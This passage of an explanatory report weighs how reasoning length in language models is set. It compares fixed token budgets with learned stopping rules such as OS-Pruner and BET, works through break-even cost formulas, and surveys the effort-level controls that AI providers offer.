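Rules that used only one signal did worse. Choosing among four of them, based on confidence, uncertainty, jumps in confidence and repeated answers, saved less than the fixed budget did in 13 of the 15 combinations. DEER succeeded in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, and the results probably differ because Dong and colleagues checked at set lengths instead of at turning points. That change halved DEER's saving in the other paper. Dong and colleagues also required statistical confidence that lost questions would stay within the limit. A signal that occasionally indicates high confidence in a wrong answer can meet that requirement only with a very cautious threshold.

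#### When the comparison changes

Whether the learned rule or the fixed budget does better depends on how many lost questions the operator will accept. As the limit rose from 5% to 20%, the better option changed at least once in 8 of the 15 combinations. The result also depends on what checking costs. Where a provider charges a quarter of the output price to re-send the trace at each check, the learned rule with 14 checks saved nothing in most cases, and the fixed budget was always better. On a server that kept the trace in memory, the checks added almost no overhead, and waiting times fell in line with token counts.

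Both options can fail when the questions change. Dong and colleagues certified each option on one set of questions and tested it on another, and each lost more than 5% of the questions in 18 of 44 pairs of sets. With Qwen3-8B, a fixed budget set on primary-school problems lost 22.6% of MATH-500 questions, and the learned rule lost 21.6%. The learned rule reads the model's trial answers, but this gave it no extra protection. Recalibrating on new questions brought losses back within the limit every time.

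Certifying the 5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 such questions, all without a loss. If the true loss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no losses in 59 questions would be $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%.

### How far this answers the objection

The objection to human limits is strongest when the signal is trained into the model. Dong and colleagues compared their certified options with AdaptThink, which trains a model to skip reasoning based on its own success rates. On MATH-500, the AdaptThink model used 56.3% fewer tokens than the model it started from and was slightly more accurate, at 89.9% against 89.0%. The best certified option saved 24.9% and scored 86.8%. On MMLU-Pro, AdaptThink saved 19.6%, against 28.5% for the fixed budget, and lost 9.5% of the questions, nearly twice the permitted share. Its developers trained it on mathematics, so its advantage may not extend to subjects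 in which they did not measure the model's abilities.

The case against a human-set limit is much weaker for a model that an operator can't retrain. The oracle's results leave plenty of room for a better stopping rule, even after discounting lucky answers. Current signals achieve only part of that improvement, and how much depends on the subject, the model and the overhead of checking. A fixed budget tested on the operator's own questions is already based on the model's own performance. Its average saving is within about two points of the learned rule's, and it needs no access to the model's probabilities.

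## Which choices about reasoning length must people make?

Setting a limit on reasoning involves estimating how much additional tokens would improve the answer and deciding whether that improvement is worth the extra time and money. Accuracy curves and the model's own record can inform the estimate, but people must decide what the improvement is worth, because that depends on what the answer is for.

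### When to continue

Let $v$ be what a right answer is worth to the user, compared with a wrong one. Let $\Delta p$ be the rise in the chance of a right answer from some further stretch of reasoning, and $c$ the cost of that stretch. The model should continue while

$$v \cdot \Delta p > c$$

Suppose 1,000 more tokens cost $0.01 and raise the chance of success from 80% to 82%. The expected gain is 2% of $v$, the value of a right answer, so continuing is worthwhile only if $v$ is more than $0.50. A company that sorts millions of customer comments might value each correct label at $0.05, so it should stop. An accountant checking a tax return might value a right answer at $200 and should continue, even if the model's chances are the same and both users have estimated them correctly.

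The break-even value rises with the price of tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a price of five cents per 1,000 tokens, which raises the break-even value for the same two-point gain to $2.50. Waiting time also raises it. At 100 tokens a second, 1,000 tokens take ten seconds, which are worth ten cents to someone who values an hour at $36. Adding that to the original one-cent token price raises the break-even value from $0.50 to $5.50. For a job that runs overnight, the wait adds nothing.

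Considering only the next stretch of reasoning can lead to stopping too early. Suppose a model uses the next 1,000 tokens to set up an equation, which leaves its chance of a right answer at 80%, and the 1,000 after that to solve it, which raises the chance to 90%. Judged alone, the first stretch is a waste. Together the two cost two cents, which is worth it for anyone who values a right answer at more than 20 cents. Stopping therefore has to be compared with the best continuation, however long that is.

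### A policy that learns the rule

*OS-Pruner* trains a policy to make that comparison from the trace. Its reward for stopping after step $i$ is

$$r_i = A_i - \lambda L_i$$

where $A_i$ is 1 if the answer at that point is right and 0 if it is wrong, $L_i$ is the number of tokens so far, and $\lambda$ is the price of a token in units of accuracy. Dividing the dollar cost of a token by $v$ gives $\lambda$, so each setting implies a value for a right answer:

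| $\lambda$ | Gain needed from 1,000 tokens | Implied value at $0.01 per 1,000 tokens | Implied value at $0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 points | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| 0.00002 | 2 points | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| 0.00001 | 1 point | $1 | $5 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 points | $10 | $50 |

The best achievable value from step $i$ onwards, $J_i$, satisfies

$$J_i = \max\left\{A_i,\ \mathbb{E}[J_{i+1}] - \lambda\,(L_{i+1} - L_i)\right\}$$

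with $A_i$ now standing for the chance that an answer given at step $i$ would be right. The model can stop and collect $A_i$, or pay for another step and then act as well as possible. Because $J_{i+1}$ includes everything that might follow, the formula avoids the mistake in the equation example.

Most early-stopping methods instead stop when confidence passes a fixed threshold, and the paper proves that this can be arbitrarily worse. For example, two traces might be equally common, with a 10% chance of a right answer if either stops now. In one, 1,000 more tokens make the answer certain. In the other, 20,000 more tokens lead to a wrong answer. With $\lambda$ at 0.00002, continuing is worth 0.98 in the good trace and −0.40 in the bad one. The best policy continues only the good trace and averages 0.54. A confidence threshold has to treat both alike, so it averages 0.10 if it stops them and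 0.29 if it continues them. The proof assumes that something in the trace tells the two apart, since otherwise no policy can beat the threshold.

The training works as follows:

1. The reasoning model answers about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and the software discards traces that don't finish within 15,000 tokens.
2. After every paragraph, the software forces a final answer and grades it. This took between one and four days on four A100 chips, depending on the model.
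3. The policy, a copy of the model's last two layers with a small output unit, learns to give a probability of stopping after each paragraph. The reasoning model itself doesn't change.
4. Training starts with a high $\lambda$ and lowers it in stages. When the researchers started with a low one, the policy got stuck and almost always let the trace run to its end.

These are the results, with average reasoning tokens in brackets. DRPO-7B is a version of the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model that other researchers had already trained to be brief.

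| Model | Primary-school problems | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 7B, full trace | 88.7% (1,219) | 77.4% (3,377) | 48.0% (9,873) |
| With OS-Pruner | 88.0% (496) | 78.1% (1,325) | 47.1% (9,190) |
| gpt-oss-20b, full trace | 93.4% (278) | 92.3% (1,126) | 67.5% (6,001) |
| With OS-Pruner | 92.7% (223) | 89.4% (728) | 66.0% (5,617) |
| DRPO-7B, full trace | 91.5% (398) | 85.6% (1,096) | 44.4% (4,359) |
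| With OS-Pruner | 91.0% (322) | 85.7% (807) | 36.9% (2,006) |

On the distilled model, the policy clearly beat a classifier of the same design with a fixed threshold, which scored 76.9% on MATH-500 with 2,247 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, it matched FlashThink, in which a separate model judges whether the reasoning is sufficient. The distilled model's 77.4% on MATH-500 is low because the software allowed only a bare answer after the reasoning. The model did better when it could continue working in its answer. All the tests used mathematics and models with at most 20 billion parameters.

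The DRPO-7B row depends heavily on how much the researchers penalized lost accuracy. They trained policies at several values of $\lambda$ and reported the one with the best combined score for tokens saved and accuracy lost. They describe a weight of 7 on the relative loss of accuracy. With that formula, the reported policy would average about −0.07 across the three question sets, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged. The published average of +0.20 matches a weight of 5 on the loss in percentage points. The policy lost 7.5 points on AIME, and whether that makes it a mistake or the best available depends on the weight, which no experiment can determine.

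### Giving up on questions the model won't solve

A rule that stops reasoning only once the answer settles may never stop on a question the model can't solve. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nice Fold or Hero Call*, train models to decline such questions. The title uses poker terms for giving up a losing hand and for staying in against poor odds. Their method, Budget-Efficient Thinking (BET), separates difficulty from solvability. Two questions can look equally hard, although longer reasoning would solve one and the other would stay unsolved at every length tested.

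A model trained with BET starts by forecasting its chance of success and the share of the maximum length it will need. It then either reasons or declares the question unsolvable. Training uses GRPO with 16 attempts per question and rewards them like this:

| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right | +1, plus up to 0.30 for a short answer |
| Wrong | 0 to −0.20, falling with length |
| Gives up, and no attempt succeeded | +0.10 |
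| Gives up, though some attempt succeeded | −0.80 |

The bonus for a short answer applies only if the success rate exceeds 20% and the answer is shorter than the average length of the shortest 30% of correct answers. A further penalty applies when the opening forecast does not match the measured success rate or length. If the model gives up on all 16 attempts, the software makes it try on one, so a question can leave the hopeless group as the model improves.

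These rewards imply a break-even chance of success. An attempt with success rate $s$ that uses a share $u$ of the maximum length is worth $s - 0.2u(1-s)$, and giving up is worth at most 0.10, so trying is better when

$$s > \frac{0.10 + 0.2u}{1 + 0.2u}$$

The threshold is 14% for an attempt that uses a quarter of the maximum and 25% for one that uses all of it. In practice the threshold is lower, because giving up risks the −0.80 penalty whenever another attempt might succeed.

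The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics questions, with token counts in brackets. It lists BET with two sizes of reward for giving up.

| Model | Untouched | DR. SAF | BET, reward 0.10 | BET, reward 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.6% (10,500) | 74.5% (6,300) | 74.9% (4,600) | 75.9% (5,800) |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 7B | 61.2% (8,500) | 64.0% (5,000) | 64.4% (4,100) | 65.2% (5,200) |
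| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 14B | 68.0% (7,400) | 69.0% (4,500) | 69.7% (3,900) | 70.7% (5,200) |

When BET gives up on a question, the tests count it as wrong. On science, narrative and logic questions, which it hadn't trained on, the version with the larger reward used 53% to 58% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy rose by one to two points. Two of the mathematics sets contain only 30 and 40 questions, so the token savings are much better established than the accuracy gains.

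Most of the difference between BET and DR. SAF comes from questions that Qwen3-4B had failed 16 times out of 16. On those, BET used 8% of the original tokens and DR. SAF used 76%. On questions Qwen3-4B had solved sometimes, BET used 70% and DR. SAF used 61%. By the end of training, the model gave up on only 0.7% of attempts at questions it had originally solved at least once.

Sixteen failures don't prove that a model can't answer a question. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time. At a cent per 1,000 tokens, a full attempt of 16,384 tokens costs about 16 cents, so a 5% chance is worth taking for anyone who values a right answer above about $3.30. BET's rewards are fixed, so they are the same for that person as for someone who would rather have a quick refusal.

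### Human choices in methods that follow the model

Both methods take their estimates from the model's own results, but their designers still made many decisions. DR. SAF also depends on such decisions, including its success thresholds of 90% and 10%.

| Choice | OS-Pruner | BET |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $\lambda$ | Four reward sizes, plus the weights on the forecast |
| Thresholds | None for stopping | 16 failures out of 16, 20% success, the shortest 30% |
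| Training questions | About 40,000 competition mathematics problems | 20,000 mathematics problems, spread evenly over human difficulty labels |
| Longest output | 15,000 tokens | 16,384 tokens |

Zhou and colleagues varied some of these settings. Their measurements can settle which right answers to use as a target, at least for these models. The shortest 30% worked better than the shortest 20%, which lowered accuracy by about two points, or the shortest 40%, which used more tokens for no gain. The best reward for giving up depends on how much a right answer is worth, so measurement alone can't settle it. Halving the reward from 0.10 to 0.05 gave Qwen3-4B one more point of accuracy on the mathematics sets but used 1,200 more tokens per question. At a cent per 1,000 tokens, that pays off if a right answer is worth more than $1.20.

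If any human influence on reasoning length counts as bias, every method is biased, because each one includes a human choice about how much extra success justifies using more tokens. Chen and colleagues' argument is narrower. It depends on people misjudging what is hard for a model, and this choice doesn't require anyone to judge difficulty. A badly chosen threshold can still waste tokens or lose correct answers, but it applies to measured success rates, so another measurement can expose the error.

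The choice of training questions matters more. Both teams used mathematics with short answers that software can check, so the models learned their limits in that subject. BET carried over fairly well to the three other subjects in its tests, but nobody has shown that it would for legal advice or essays, where people would first have to decide what counts as a right answer.

BET also uses human difficulty labels directly, although Zhou and colleagues argue that such labels can't provide stable targets. The labels determine the mix of training questions and help set the forecasts in the worked examples that the model imitates before reinforcement learning begins. The effect is probably small because later training replaces those forecasts with measured values, but Zhou and colleagues don't report a version without the labels.

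A model could also try to infer how much a correct answer matters to the user. A good model may notice that a question about a drug dose matters more than one for a pub quiz. But it would be guessing at priorities that the user already knows and can state in a few words.

### Controllable and adaptive methods

Alomrani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Budget*, a survey, divide the field by who fixes the amount of computation. Controllable methods keep to a budget that the user sets in advance. Adaptive methods vary the computation with the difficulty of the problem and the abilities of the model. In symbols, with $P$ for performance and $E$ for efficiency on problem $x$ with reasoning $r$:

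$$\text{controllable:}\ \max_r P(r,x)\ \text{ subject to }\ E(r,x) \ge \frac{1}{C}$$

$$\text{adaptive:}\ \max_r P(r,x) + \alpha E(r,x)$$

If efficiency is one divided by the number of tokens, the first formula sets a token budget of $C$. L1 trains a model to reason to a requested length, so it is controllable. BET and OS-Pruner are adaptive.

The survey ranks adaptive methods as ultimately more practical because they need no budget in advance. But someone must still choose $\alpha$, the weight on efficiency, which plays the same role as $\lambda$. This choice directly sets the tradeoff between efficiency and the gains from longer reasoning, and the method then determines the length. Choosing a budget sets the tradeoff indirectly, by giving up any gains beyond the limit. A user with a deadline still needs a budget.

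### What the main services let users set

Anthropic and Google have moved from token budgets to named levels of effort, and OpenAI also uses named levels. The model decides how much to reason at the chosen level. A separate cap on output sets the maximum.

| Service | What the user sets | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | One of five effort levels | Whether to reason, and how much |
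| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | One of five effort levels | How much to reason at that level |
| Google, Gemini 3 | A thinking level | How much to reason, up to a maximum depth |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | A token budget, or automatic | How much to reason within the budget |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 and later | A token budget, and on some models whether to reason at all | How much to reason within the budget |

Anthropic's *Effort* calls the effort setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, Claude still reasons about sufficiently hard problems, but less than it would at a higher one. The person therefore chooses how readily the model uses tokens, and the model judges how hard each problem is. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* says that only the cap on total output is a hard limit. When Claude uses tools, the cap applies to each request separately, so it doesn't limit the output of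 the whole task. Exact reasoning budgets are disappearing from Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects them with an error, according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*.

OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at every effort level. It also offers a "pro" mode that does more work on a question, and it charges for all of that work at the normal token price.

Google introduced a thinking level setting with Gemini 3 (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*). On older Gemini models, Google Cloud users can set a token limit. If they don't, the model determines its own reasoning length, up to 8,192 tokens. Using both controls in a request to a Gemini 3 model returns an error.

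Qwen still uses a hard budget, so when the reasoning trace reaches the limit, the model stops reasoning and answers immediately. On some models, users can also turn reasoning off for one turn with a short command in the prompt. Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking* distinguishes hybrid models, where users can switch reasoning off, from models that always reason.

Defaults matter because many customers never change them. Anthropic set the default reasoning level for Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, whereas earlier Opus models used high, so a customer who switches models without choosing a level gets a lower one. The provider's choice of default affects what that customer pays, though nobody misjudged how hard the customer's questions were.

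A user who picks low effort because a question looks easy is making the kind of estimate that Chen and colleagues object to, though the model can partly correct it by reasoning anyway when the problem turns out to be hard. But a user who picks it because the answer hardly matters is giving the model information it lacks.

The effort levels have no published exchange rate between tokens and accuracy, so an operator has to measure one. The same name can also mean different amounts of reasoning on different models. Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and advises customers to test every level again on their own tasks. Suppose a test gives these results (the numbers are invented):

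| Effort | Accuracy | Cost per question | Worth choosing over the level below if a right answer is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | $0.02 | – |
| Medium | 86% | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| High | 88% | $0.15 | $5.00 |

An operator who values a right answer at $2 should choose medium. But with only 100 test questions, the two-point gap between medium and high could easily be chance.

Operators can use the same kind of test to choose between a learned stopping rule and a fixed budget. Dong and colleagues found that committing to one in advance lost up to 27.4 percentage points of savings on some workloads. Choosing with a test on the operator's own questions kept savings within 11.6 points of the better method, and that worst case had only 99 test questions.
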